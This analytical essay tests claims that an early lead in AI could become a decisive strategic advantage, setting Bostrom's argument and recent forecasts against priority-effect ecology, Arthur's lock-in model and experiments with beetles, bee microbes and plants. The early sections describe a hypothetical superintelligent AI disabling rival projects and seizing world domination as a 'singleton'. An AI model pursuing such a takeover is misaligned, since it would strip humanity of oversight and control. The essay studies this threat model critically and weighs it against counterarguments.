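# How durable is a head start? Testing claims of decisive AI advantage against ecology and markets

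## What a decisive advantage is, and how to test whether a lead lasts

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) to describe what the first project to build an AI far exceeding human ability might gain. Forecasters and AI executives have since made related claims about the rivalry between the United States and China. Whether those claims are right depends partly on how AI develops. It also depends on how much it helps to arrive first, and for how long, which ecologists and business researchers have studied more generally for decades.

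Bostrom counts an actor's advantage as decisive only if it is sufficient for the actor "to achieve complete world domination". *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes this as the capability to take over the world. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as decisive depends on the period, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also be much harder than destruction, because the holder may have to be safe from every existing and future attack. On this reading, a state that can destroy all its rivals has no decisive strategic advantage if they can destroy it in return.

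### Bostrom's argument

The argument has three steps. A project gets ahead, its lead grows, and it uses the lead before rivals catch up.

Getting ahead is easier than staying ahead. Bostrom expects gaps to open between projects even if early progress doesn't speed up later progress, because some have better staff or happen on better ideas. He looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop in the twentieth century, including the fission bomb, satellites and long-range missiles. The gaps between the leader and the nearest follower were roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months, so an ordinary lead in a strategic technology runs from a few months to a few years.

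Most of the weight falls on the growth of the lead. Bostrom writes the speed at which a system improves as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is the "optimization power" (roughly, the skilled effort that goes into improving it), and R is "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. At first, human researchers supply nearly all of O. A more capable system can do more of the work itself, until it contributes more than its own project and the rest of the world combined, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. After that, every gain in I raises O, which speeds up the next gain. If the system supplies all the effort, intelligence grows exponentially when R is constant and faster when R falls.

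Suppose a project needs one year to go from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with nine months to reach the crossover and three months for the rest. Its nearest rival is six months behind. When the leader finishes, the rival is halfway through its own year and three months short of the crossover. The lead is still six months, but the gap in capability has become enormous because only the leader has been through the rapid growth that follows the crossover. Bostrom compares the two projects to cyclists on a steep hill, where the distance between them grows once the one in front goes over the top.

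The leader must then use its lead. In Bostrom's scenario, it disables the competing projects and forms a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A leader might not do this. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann advocated threatening or launching a first strike. The American government instead proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, and the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union built its own bomb. Bostrom suspects that an AI in the same position might show less restraint than a government, since it might not share humans' aversion to risk.

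He thinks whether a single project wins depends on how long the climb to superintelligence takes. If it takes days or weeks, he thinks it highly unlikely that two projects would make the climb at the same time. If it takes many years or decades, several projects would probably climb together. For speeds in between, either outcome is possible.

Recent versions of the claim mostly concern states, and some involve less than domination. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, was more tentative in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote in January 2025 that it was unclear whether an American monopoly on powerful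 AI would last, but that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help make smarter ones. By May 2026, Anthropic itself was arguing in *2028* that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China. The proposed mechanism is that more computing power allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, which yield better models that help to build their successors. Yet Anthropic also describes the contest as ongoing rather than as a race with a finish line, and a lasting lead in such a contest is much weaker than the advantage Bostrom had in mind.

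### The case against

Sceptics answer that technological leads have usually eroded through diffusion, as rivals copy, buy, steal or independently rediscover what the leader knows. They add that one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world, and that weaker parties tend to ally against a front-runner. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo set out this view in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* before arguing against it.

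Bostrom grants that imitation works against the leader, but he doubts that this effect keeps getting stronger as the gap widens. A follower who is far enough behind may be unable to use the leader's advances even after seeing them, and a leader who is far enough ahead may be able to stop leaks or sabotage its competitors. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. Both expect advances to spread to competitors, but they disagree about whether AI will improve itself fast enough to outpace that spread.

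### Four questions about arriving first

People who argue about AI leads often move between claims that need separate evidence. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, complains about this in Amodei's writing, and asks on which capabilities a country is supposed to lead, by how much, for how long, and how a marginal advantage on a frontier model turns into military domination. The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* likewise finds several hidden premises in the case for racing, starting with the premise that any AI technology could give a modern superpower a decisive advantage at all. For a head start in general, four questions need separate answers:

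1. Does arriving first help at all?
2. Does the help last after rivals arrive?
3. Does it exclude rivals?
4. Does it give power over them?

Southwest Airlines shows how much the answers can differ. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* calls the airline the pioneer of low-cost carriers. Southwest has been flying since 1971 and is still among the largest American airlines. If its early start explains part of that success, the benefit of arriving first has lasted for half a century. But other airlines have built large businesses on the same low-cost model, and Southwest has never been able to control their routes or fares.

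It is hard to gain power over rivals through economic success alone. Christiano calculated that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times as productive, it would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. With a thousandfold gain, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano thought others were significantly more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start taking everyone else's.

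Nuclear weapons make the step even harder. Guests on a podcast by Luisa Rodriguez argued that even an AI-assisted first strike that was 95% effective would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged, presumably because the surviving weapons could still destroy the attacker's cities. They thought cyberattacks on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons were more plausible, since those networks are not protected by a bunker 700 metres underground. Whether an AI lead is decisive therefore depends on which capabilities it provides, and a country could lead by every commercial measure without being able to carry out such an attack.

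Even a lead that would otherwise vanish within a few years can bring lasting power if its holder acts in time, which is what advocates of a nuclear first strike had in mind in the 1940s. Evidence that leads usually fade is therefore strong evidence against the idea that an AI leader would stay ahead through competition alone, but weaker evidence against the idea that it could use a brief lead to stop the competition.

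### What ecologists and business researchers study

No one has ever built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how often the first to do so stays ahead. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), which tries to model when economic feedback makes a lead self-reinforcing, starts from the complaint that the debate often relies on competing intuitions. Forecasters commonly approach an unprecedented event by looking for a wider class of events that it resembles. Early arrival is one such class, and there are two large bodies of research on it, one in ecology and one on markets.

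Ecologists call it a priority effect when the outcome of competition between species depends on which arrived first or was more abundant at the start. The first plant to grow on bare ground may keep out another species that would have kept it out if the order had been reversed. Stroud, Delory and colleagues, in *Priority effects transcend scales and disciplines in biology*, distinguish two mechanisms. In niche preemption, early arrivals use up resources that later ones need. In niche modification, early arrivals change local conditions, which can hurt later arrivals or help them. Desert shrubs, for example, cast shade in which more delicate plants can grow. Priority effects also occur in settings as different as infections, where some malaria strains that remain rare when researchers infect mice with several strains at once can dominate when introduced first.

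In business, a first-mover advantage is a benefit that a firm gains from acting before its rivals, rather than from being better than them. The economist Marvin Lieberman and the marketing scholar David Montgomery, whose 1988 review made the term popular, proposed three sources for it: a lead in technology, control of scarce assets such as good sites or distribution channels, and the loyalty of early customers. Control of scarce assets closely resembles niche preemption. Lieberman later looked back on the subject in UCLA Anderson Review and said only that "being first is better in some circumstances".

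Ecologists can introduce the same two species in both orders, many times over, and so separate the effect of being early from the effect of being a stronger competitor. Nobody can rerun the history of a market, so a pioneer that prospers may simply have been a good company to begin with. However, firms resemble AI laboratories more closely than plants do, because they plan, imitate one another and hire each other's staff. Neither plants nor ordinary firms redesign themselves to become more intelligent, which is the main reason to doubt that either kind of evidence settles the matter for AI.

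### Measuring a lead against the pace of competition

How much a head start of a few months matters depends on how fast the competitors move. If a bacterium divides once an hour, six months is more than 4,000 generations, enough time for a species to fill its habitat, use up the food and evolve before a rival arrives. For a carmaker that takes five years to develop a new model, six months is a tenth of the development time, and a competitor may be well into developing its own model by the time the first car goes on sale.

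Ecologists have also had to decide how long an effect must last to count. Stroud and colleagues recount that early researchers required communities to remain different for longer than it takes for all their individuals to be replaced, a condition that experiments on long-lived plants rarely meet. Many mathematical ecologists are stricter and count only differences that remain at a stable equilibrium, however long that takes to reach. Stroud and colleagues think this is too strict for practical use, because disturbances keep most real communities from reaching equilibrium and a transient lead can still have lasting consequences. They also point out that studies of microbes and of fossils cover comparable spans when time is measured in generations instead of years.

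For AI laboratories, a rough equivalent of the generation is the time in which capability doubles. Suppose that a follower retraces the leader's path L months later, and that capability doubles every T months. The leader is then

2^(L/T)

times as capable as the follower at any moment. With a doubling time of eighteen months, which Bostrom uses as an illustration, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.26 times as capable. With a doubling time of one month, the same six months make it 64 times as capable. There is no agreed unit of general capability in which such ratios would be exact, so the numbers show only how strongly the value of a lead depends on T. The formula also locates the dispute between Bostrom and the sceptics. Self-improvement shortens T, while diffusion shortens L.

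Kokotajlo's defence of decisive advantage relies on the same kind of conversion, though Kokotajlo later judged one of its key arguments flawed. If history runs ten to a hundred times faster, then as much can happen in three years, or even four months, as would otherwise take thirty years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. If so, a six-month lead is a bigger advantage now than it was two years ago, provided that followers still need six months to close it. They may need less time, because the tools that speed up the leader's research can also speed up theirs.

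The leader also needs time to turn better software into something rivals cannot undo, such as factories or weapons. Bostrom notes that growth that depends on physical construction takes longer than growth through better algorithms. If a laboratory's models double in ability every month and its nearest competitor is six months behind, the laboratory has only about six months to build anything before the competitor's models are as good as the laboratory's are now.

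## Mathematical models of when the first arrival wins

A head start is permanent if the leader's presence stops later rivals from growing. If a rival can still grow, even very slowly, it will eventually take some or all of the leader's place. Ecologists have built simple models to work out which will happen when species share a habitat, and economists have done the same for technologies that share a market.

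### Two species in one habitat

The ecological model goes back to Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed it in the 1920s. In an empty habitat, a small population grows at a constant rate r. If r is 1 per year, the population multiplies by about 2.7 each year. Growth slows as the habitat fills up and stops at the carrying capacity, the largest population that the habitat can support. If N is the population as a fraction of this capacity, then

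dN/dt = r N (1 − N)

The term in brackets is the fraction of the capacity that is still free. A second species takes up some of it too, so the equations for a resident (N1) and a newcomer (N2) each need one more term:

dN1/dt = r N1 (1 − N1 − a12 N2)

dN2/dt = r N2 (1 − N2 − a21 N1)

The coefficient a21 measures how much each resident slows the newcomers' growth, relative to how much each newcomer slows it. The coefficient a12 measures the newcomer's effect on the resident in the same way. In the examples below, both species have the same r and a carrying capacity of 1, so they differ only in these two coefficients and in when they arrive.

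Suppose the resident has filled the habitat when the first few newcomers arrive. N1 is then 1 and N2 is close to 0, so the newcomers grow at rate r(1 − a21). They spread if a21 is below 1 and die out if it is above 1.

If both coefficients are 1.5, each species harms the other more than it harms itself. A few newcomers in a full habitat then decline at the rate 0.5r, whichever species got there first. When both are present in larger numbers, the resident's growth rate per individual exceeds the newcomer's by 0.5r(N1 − N2), which is positive whenever the resident is more numerous. So the species that is ahead gets further ahead until the other disappears. The two could in theory stay level at 40% of capacity each, but even a slight disturbance that put one ahead would lead to the other's disappearance. Ecologists call the two possible outcomes alternative stable states, because either can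 last indefinitely and which one occurs depends on history.

Now suppose the newcomer is the stronger competitor, so that the resident's effect on it is 0.8 and its effect on the resident is 1.2. The newcomer always wins, even if it starts at 0.1% of capacity and the resident has filled the habitat, so arriving first only delays the resident's defeat. The newcomer grows at 0.2r at first. To draw level, it has to increase about a thousandfold relative to the resident, which takes ln(1000)/(0.2r), or roughly 35/r. If r is 1 per year, the resident keeps its lead for about 35 years and falls to 0.1% of capacity after about another 35.

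The delay becomes much longer if the resident's effect on the newcomer is 0.98 instead of 0.8, because the newcomer then grows at only 0.02r at first. If the newcomer's effect on the resident is still 1.2, its growth speeds up as it becomes more common, and it draws level after about 240/r. If that effect is only 1.02, so that the two species are almost equally strong, the newcomer draws level after about 345/r.

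A temporary lead can look permanent for longer than anyone is likely to observe it. With r at 1 per year, 345/r is more than three centuries, and after the first hundred years the newcomer would still occupy less than 1% of the habitat. If the resident's effect were 1.02 instead of 0.98, it would keep the newcomer out forever. An ecologist who watched both habitats for a century might not notice any difference, because both would contain mostly residents and a few newcomers.

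If the stronger newcomer (the one that faces an effect of 0.8) starts at 1% of capacity instead of 0.1%, it draws level after 23/r instead of 35/r. This tenfold increase in starting numbers shortens the delay by only a third, because populations grow exponentially. By contrast, raising the resident's effect on the newcomer from 0.8 to 0.98 makes the newcomer's initial growth ten times slower.

### The stabilization potential

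Ecologists often combine the coefficients into a single number, the stabilization potential. Zou and Rudolf (2023), in *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects*, define it in a way that amounts to

1 − √(a12 a21 / (a11 a22))

where a11 and a22 are the effects that each species has on its own kind, both of which are 1 in the examples above. A positive value means that, on average, each species limits itself more than it limits the other, which helps the two to coexist. A negative value means that they limit each other more than themselves, so a species gains an advantage simply from being common.

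| Resident's effect on newcomer | Newcomer's effect on resident | Newcomer's initial growth | Time until newcomer draws level | Stabilization potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5r | never | −0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.2r | 35/r | 0.02 |
| 0.98 | 1.2 | 0.02r | 240/r | −0.08 |
| 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.02r | 345/r | 0.0002 |

A negative value is necessary for a priority effect but not sufficient. The value is based on the average of the two species' effects, but a priority effect requires both to be above 1, so the species must be fairly evenly matched. If the resident's effect is 0.98 and the newcomer's is 1.2, the value is −0.08, yet the newcomer still wins because the resident's effect is slightly too weak to keep it out.

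How evenly matched depends on their growth rates as well. Song, Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling the effects of external perturbations on coexistence and priority effects*, give the exact condition for species with different growth rates:

α21/α11 > r2/r1 > α22/α12

Here the α coefficients measure the reduction in growth directly, instead of as a fraction of r, so a species that grows faster also has a higher carrying capacity. If each species limits the other 1.5 times as much as it limits itself, arriving first decides the outcome only if the newcomer's growth rate is between two thirds and one and a half times the resident's. A newcomer that grows faster than that always wins, and one that grows more slowly always loses. Song and colleagues applied the theory to 18 annual plant species from California and found that the range of growth rates that allowed coexistence was typically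 wider than the range that allowed priority effects.

Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019), in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects*, tested these conditions on four strains of yeast that live in flower nectar. They grew one strain alone for 48 hours in artificial nectar, added a small number of cells of another, and measured whether the second strain could grow. They repeated this for every pair, in both orders, in nectar with different levels of sugar and acidity.

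Grainger and colleagues analysed 32 combinations of yeast strains and nectar. Of these, 29 had a negative stabilization potential, but only 13 showed a priority effect. In the other 16, one strain was so much stronger that it could invade regardless of which arrived first. A weaker strain could sometimes keep a stronger one out by arriving first, but it could never displace an established one. High sugar made priority effects more likely because it reduced the difference in strength between the strains. Fewer than half of the 13 priority effects were statistically clear, so the exact proportion is uncertain. Negative values may also be unusually common among nectar yeasts, since the researchers report that they occurred on average 17% of the time in earlier tests of the theory, most of them on annual plants.

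### How early arrivals keep others out

The coefficients measure how strongly species affect one another, but not the mechanisms involved. In a 2015 review, the ecologist Tadashi Fukami sorted these mechanisms into niche preemption and niche modification, the two that Stroud and colleagues also distinguish. *Wide-ranging consequences of priority effects governed by an overarching factor* describes an example of niche modification in flower nectar, where a common bacterium made the nectar more acidic in experiments and so suppressed a yeast that arrived later. In the field, either bacteria or yeasts tended to dominate each flower, as one would expect if the outcome depended on which arrived first.

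Fukami also argued that arrival order matters only if the surrounding region contains species that can exclude one another and the early species grows fast enough to use up resources or change conditions before its rivals arrive.

The first requirement for arrival order to matter in the end is that at least one species in the region cannot invade another. Experiments by Fukami's laboratory suggest that rivals with similar needs are more likely to exclude each other. Stanford University's *Niche-based predictions* reports that priority effects among nectar microbes are stronger between close relatives, but that the species' characteristics predict the strength of these effects twice as well as relatedness does. These characteristics are how much the species' needs overlap, what each requires from its environment, and how much each changes it.

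The second requirement is about speed, and the model shows how long a head start must be. Suppose again that both coefficients are 1.5 and the first species starts at 0.1% of capacity in an empty habitat. It takes about 7/r to reach half of capacity. If a rival arrives with ten times as many individuals as the first species started with, the first species needs a head start of at least 2.3/r to match that number. With a shorter head start, the rival outnumbers it on arrival and wins.

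### Greater numbers and changed individuals

In the standard model, arriving early helps only because it gives a species time to become more numerous. Each resident has the same effect on a newcomer, however long ago the resident's species arrived. Zou and Rudolf call this a frequency-dependent priority effect. They contrast it with a trait-dependent priority effect, in which arriving early changes the individuals or how each one affects its rivals, so the advantage doesn't require greater numbers. For example, dragonfly larvae that hatch early grow large enough to eat those that hatch later, and early arrivals on a coral reef can become more aggressive towards latecomers.

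Zou and Rudolf include such effects by replacing the constant coefficients with functions of the difference in arrival time. For example, a resident that is no older than the newcomer might have an effect of 0.8 on it, and lose. With a month's head start, the resident might be large enough to raise this effect to 1.3 and keep the newcomer out. But if the newcomers later grew to the same size, the effect would fall back to 0.8 and the resident would start to lose ground. A trait-dependent lead ends when the difference in traits does, unless the early species has already turned it into a more durable advantage.

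A longer head start affects the two types differently. When only numbers matter, the winner changes abruptly as the lead passes a threshold. When traits matter, an extra week might make the resident slightly stronger, change the proportions in which the two species coexist, or allow one to exclude the other.

The two types can also work against each other. Zou and Rudolf simulated two species that compete for the same food every year. In their model, the species that emerges earlier in the year feeds faster. A species that had established itself several years before its rival, and had become more numerous, could still die out if it emerged later each year. In other cases the two types reinforce each other. The nectar bacterium's acid slows the growth of each yeast cell, which is a trait-dependent effect. Over a longer period, the acid also helps the bacteria multiply, giving them an advantage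 in numbers.

Researchers rarely observe both types in the same experiment. Zou and Rudolf reviewed 268 studies of priority effects and could compare the lengths of 257. About 42% lasted one generation or less, mostly because they concerned slow-growing organisms such as plants, fish and amphibians. Another 47% lasted more than five generations, mostly with microbes and other fast-growing organisms. The short studies often show how early arrival changes individuals, but not whether the advantage lasts. The long ones can show which species survives, but they seldom measure changes in individuals.

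### Six possible outcomes, including defeat for the early species

Once the effects between species can change with their history, being first can even be a disadvantage. Song, Fukami and Saavedra (2021), in *Untangling the complexity of priority effects in multispecies communities*, listed every possible outcome for two species without assuming any particular equations. When species B arrives where A is established, A can keep B out, B can replace A, or both can survive. The same three results are possible when A arrives where B is established. That makes nine combinations, but some differ only in which species has which name. Six remain:

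| Outcome | B arrives where A is established | A arrives where B is established |
|---|---|---|
| Both survive in either order | both survive | both survive |
| The same species always wins | B replaces A | B keeps A out |
| The first arrival wins | A keeps B out | B keeps A out |
| Both survive eventually, but only after a particular order of arrival | B replaces A | both survive |
| One or both survive, depending on which is first | A keeps B out | both survive |
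| The late arrival always wins | B replaces A | A replaces B |

The standard model produces only the first three. It cannot produce the last, in which the late arrival always wins, because each species can invade when the other is established only if both coefficients are below 1, and in that case the two coexist. For the late arrival to win every time, an established species has to become weaker than it was when it arrived. This could happen if a plant gradually filled the soil around it with diseases that attack only its own species. If both species kept returning, they would replace each other indefinitely.

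The number of possible patterns grows with the number of competitors. Song and colleagues count 41,979 for three species, most of which involve priority effects. They also analysed earlier researchers' records of what happened when each species arrived in two laboratory communities. A community of three algae had three lasting outcomes and a cycle it could escape. A community of protists (mostly single-celled organisms) had two lasting outcomes and no cycle.

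In these calculations, however, the final outcome generally became more predictable when each species could arrive several times, although the improvement eventually levelled off. A species that fails at first may succeed once a third species has changed the conditions. Experiments that give each species only one chance may therefore exaggerate how much the order of arrival matters.

### Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies

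The economist W. Brian Arthur developed a similar model for technologies that become more attractive as more people use them. He set it out in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published it as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In a model by Arthur, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each chooses the technology that offers them more at that moment and keeps it. Arthur considered the case of increasing returns, in which each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next adopter. This can happen because experience improves the product, or because people benefit from using the same thing as others. The economic history entry *path dependence* gives the example of a railway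 gauge, which is more useful to a railway if more of its neighbours have the same one.

Suppose that an adopter who prefers B values it at 4 units more than A when neither has any users. Each existing user adds 0.1 to the value of a technology. This adopter will switch to A if

0.1 × (users of A − users of B) > 4

which means that A must lead by more than 40 users. Once it does, people who prefer B choose A as well. Each adoption then widens the lead, and nobody ever chooses B again. If the adopters who prefer A do so by the same 4 units, a lead of more than 40 for B has the opposite result. This is lock-in, and in the model it is bound to happen sooner or later.

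Until one technology's lead reaches a threshold, everyone follows their own preference, so the lead rises and falls like a gambler's winnings from coin tosses. If the threshold is a lead of 40 for either technology, reaching it takes about 1,600 adopters on average. A smaller lead improves a technology's chances but doesn't guarantee that it will win. For example, a technology that leads by 20 has about a three in four chance of winning.

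Those odds assume that both technologies are equally popular with new adopters. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* also gives a formula for unequal popularity. If 55% of new adopters prefer B, a lead of 20 gives A less than a 2% chance of winning. But if A gets more than 40 ahead, it wins even though most new adopters prefer B. As with two evenly matched species, a modest difference in strength can outweigh a head start, but only until the head start reaches the threshold.

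The winner may also be worse for everyone. Suppose all adopters value A at 10 units plus 0.1 per user, and B at 8 units plus 0.2 per user. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after. By the time A has 100 users it is worth 20 units, whereas B would have been worth 28 with the same number. Nobody switches, because B has no users and is worth only 8. A government would have to offer the next adopter more than 12 units to choose B, so a small subsidy would have no effect. Arthur suggested that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars in America because of a small, temporary lead in the late 1890s. He thought steam might have done as well with the same development.

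These results depend on how returns change with adoption. If each new user makes a technology less attractive, perhaps because the best dam sites are already in use, adopters favour whichever technology is behind and the two share the market. If adoption doesn't change a technology's appeal, each also ends up with about half. Arthur pointed out that lock-in can fail even under increasing returns if those returns level off. For example, if a technology's users can never add more than 3 units to its value in total, people who prefer B by 4 units will keep choosing it however far ahead A gets.

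Arthur deliberately left out much of what companies do. In his model, nobody sets prices, delays a purchase or tries to predict which technology will win. He argued that adding expectations could make lock-in more likely, since people who expect A to win have another reason to choose it. The theory became popular with technology companies. Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems, on the company's programming language: "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas."

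### What a permanent lead requires in each model

In both models, a lead becomes permanent only if being ahead makes it easier to stay ahead and this advantage outweighs whatever makes the rival better. In the ecological model, residents must limit newcomers more than the newcomers limit themselves. In the market model, technology A's extra users must matter more to an adopter than the adopter's own preference for B.

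The models differ in whether the leader's advantage has a ceiling. A species' population stops growing once it fills its habitat, and so does its ability to keep others out. A strong enough newcomer can therefore always get in, even after a thousand years. Arthur's basic model has no such limit, since every additional user makes technology A more valuable. A new technology that is better by 50 units can win some adopters only while A leads by fewer than 500 users. Given enough time, the first technology can become unbeatable by any rival, however good. This conclusion relies on the assumption that returns never level off. For a company or country that leads in AI, much therefore depends on whether additional users, data and computing power continue to strengthen its position at the same rate.

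The models also measure the lead differently. For two evenly matched species, the outcome depends on which is more abundant. In Arthur's model, it depends on the difference in the number of users. A lead of 40 means a 70–30 split among the first 100 adopters, but only 50.2% to 49.8% among the first 10,000. Someone who looked only at market shares might think the race was still close when it was about to end.

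In Zou and Rudolf's terms, the lead in Arthur's model is frequency-dependent, because each user adds the same 0.1 regardless of when they joined. Bostrom's argument about superintelligence relies mainly on an effect closer to trait-dependent, because the leader's system improves itself and can get ahead without more customers or copies. Neither the standard ecological model nor Arthur's includes a competitor that improves itself. They can show what happens if the leader becomes strong enough to keep others out, but not whether self-improvement would make it that strong.

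Even complete lock-in may not give any one company a lasting lead. Arthur assumed that both technologies were open to everyone and explicitly excluded patented techniques and trade secrets. If petrol engines drive out steam engines, many firms can still make petrol engines. Only a company that controls the winning technology benefits from lock-in the way a dominant species benefits from filling its habitat.

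Diffusion also makes lock-in harder. Suppose the developers of A and B can each copy some of what the other learns from its users, so that each user of one technology also adds 0.05 to the value of the other. A's lead is then worth only half as much to each new adopter, and A has to be more than 80 users ahead, rather than 40, before people who prefer B will choose A. If each user of A adds as much to B's value as to A's, people who prefer B will keep choosing it however large A's lead is.

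## Experiments that change which species arrives first

Ecologists have tested the effect of a head start by reversing the order in which species arrive, using insects, gut bacteria, grassland plants and the microbes that live in flowers. Arriving late nearly always harms a species, often severely. It is much less clear how long the harm lasts, because most of the experiments are short.

### A head start over several generations

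In *Consequences of phenological shifts are determined by the number of generations*, Zou and Rudolf (2026) worked with two flour beetles, pests of stored grain that ecologists have studied in laboratories for a century. The red flour beetle develops faster, while the confused flour beetle lays more eggs.

Zou and Rudolf put eggs of one beetle species into a vial with eight grams of flour, and added eggs of the other on the same day or 6, 12 or 18 days later. Either species could go first, which made seven arrival times. A beetle grows from egg to adult in about 36 days in the warm incubator, so the longest head start was half a generation. Some vials ran for 36 days and others for 72 or 108, which allowed one, two or three generations. Zou and Rudolf also varied the number of eggs and the proportion from each species. They made three copies of every combination and included some vials with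 only one species, for a total of 414 vials.

The species that arrived first always reached a higher population, and a longer head start generally meant more adults at the end. Red flour beetles that arrived early could wipe out their rivals within one generation, partly by eating them. In separate trials, red flour beetle larvae ate more confused flour beetle eggs than the reverse, and larger larvae ate more than small ones. Confused flour beetle larvae did not eat more eggs as they grew, so a longer head start gave them less of this advantage.

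Zou and Rudolf then used a version of the Lotka–Volterra model to estimate how strongly each beetle species held back its rivals. The earlier a species arrived, the more strongly each individual held back its rivals. The advantage therefore did not come from greater numbers alone and was at least partly trait-dependent. The confused flour beetle needed a head start just to affect the other species as strongly as that species affected it.

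They had expected this kind of advantage to fade. In the first generation, every early beetle is older than every late one. After two or three generations, both populations contain a mixture of eggs, larvae and adults, so an 18-day head start should matter less. In earlier theoretical work, they had predicted that each individual's effect would eventually stop depending on arrival time, and that the early species could then have an advantage only through its numbers.

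The experiment supported this only in part. When Zou and Rudolf used their estimates to predict which species would survive in the long run, arrival time made much less difference after two or three generations than after one. But the estimates did not change steadily. The species' effects on each other were more alike after two generations when the confused flour beetle had arrived early, but this similarity had disappeared after three.

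Some of the predictions were also odd. When the confused flour beetle had a head start of 12 or 18 days, the model predicted after two generations that whichever species was more numerous would win, but it did not predict this after one generation or three. After three generations, arriving at different times also raised the stabilization potential, as if the beetles had found ways to avoid competing. Zou and Rudolf suggest that late larvae may have had more food while the early ones were pupae, which do not eat. But they point out that this benefit should shrink as the generations overlap, whereas the stabilization potential rose.

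Overall, the trait-dependent advantage of a head start weakened but did not give way to an advantage based on numbers. Zou and Rudolf think the experiment may have been too short, and that their theory leaves out some of the biology. For example, if enough confused flour beetles survive the first generation, their high fertility can make up for the eggs they lose to predators. The long-run outcomes are predictions from a simple equation that does not directly represent egg-eating or any other mechanism. Even after three generations, the equation still generally predicted that if either species had a head start, one would eliminate the other rather than coexist with it.

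### Which latecomers do well

A bee emerges as an adult with almost no gut bacteria and picks them up from its nestmates. Bees in the same hive tend to have the same species of bacteria but different strains. *Priority effects drive strain-level community composition of honeybee gut microbiota* (Prasad, Santos-Matos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of arrival could produce these differences.

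Researchers fed bees that lacked gut bacteria a mixture of 12 species. Three days later, they fed the same bees a second mixture of those 12 species, with a different strain of most species. Other bees received the two mixtures in the opposite order. On the tenth day, they measured how much of each strain was in the hindgut. They also shuffled the strains to make six pairs of mixtures, so that each strain faced several sets of competitors. This gave them about 60 measurements of each strain as an early arrival and 60 as a late one.

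Bees that received both mixtures ended up with nearly the same bacteria as bees that received only the first. Of the 19 strains that Prasad and colleagues compared, 17 colonised significantly fewer bees when they arrived late, and several of these almost disappeared. The early strains had this advantage even before they filled the gut, since the researchers gave the second mixture in the middle of the period of rapid growth. On the tenth day, the total amount of each species was about the same whether the bees had received one of its strains or two, so the late strains were apparently competing with the early ones for the same places.

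One strain of *Lactobacillus apis*, ESL0263, was barely affected by arriving late. Prasad and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that its needs may overlap less with those of the early strains, or that it may be able to interfere with established bacteria.

ESL0263's success as a latecomer cannot come from a trait that all *Lactobacillus apis* share, because the other strain of that species, ESL0185, was less abundant when it arrived late. ESL0263 did even better as a latecomer when the researchers left ESL0185 out of the first mixture, so its closest rival had some effect on it. Leaving out ESL0263 did not help ESL0185, which suggests that other species caused most of ESL0185's difficulties.

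Prasad and colleagues repeated this test with two species of *Bifidobacterium*. Removing the early strain of the same species usually helped the late one, but never enough to make up for arriving late. Among the strains they could measure, the late strain gained between 1% and 50% of what it would have gained by arriving first. Some late strains of other species also benefited, especially close relatives of the removed strain. A latecomer therefore competes with a whole group of established bacteria that need similar things, and removing its most direct competitor leaves most of that group in place.

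The bees lived for only a week after the second feeding, so the experiment cannot show whether the early strains would have kept their lead. In real hives, older bees foraging outside have different strains from younger bees working inside. Changes in diet or other changes in the gut may therefore undo some of the early strains' advantage within a bee's lifetime.

An experiment on plants gives a clearer idea of which latecomers succeed. In *Priority effects can be explained by competitive traits*, van Steijn, Kardol and colleagues (2025) grew 15 grassland species in every possible pair. They planted two seedlings four centimetres apart in a pot, either on the same day or three weeks apart, and let each species in a pair go first in some pots. Each late seedling then had ten weeks to grow. The experiment used 390 pots, including some with a single plant for comparison.

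The researchers report that late plants weighed 73% less on average than plants of the same species that started at the same time as their neighbour. The true loss may be greater, because 73% matches the average of their competition index, −0.73. This index is the difference between the two weights divided by their sum, so a value of −0.73 corresponds to a loss of about 84%.

Giving one seedling a head start changed the ranking of competitors, so it did not simply add to a species' strength. When the seedlings started together, the strongest competitors were a mixture of grasses, legumes and other flowering plants, led by a tall grass, *Phalaris arundinacea*. When one seedling had a head start, the strongest were all legumes, which did the most harm to later plants when they arrived first and suffered the least when they arrived second.

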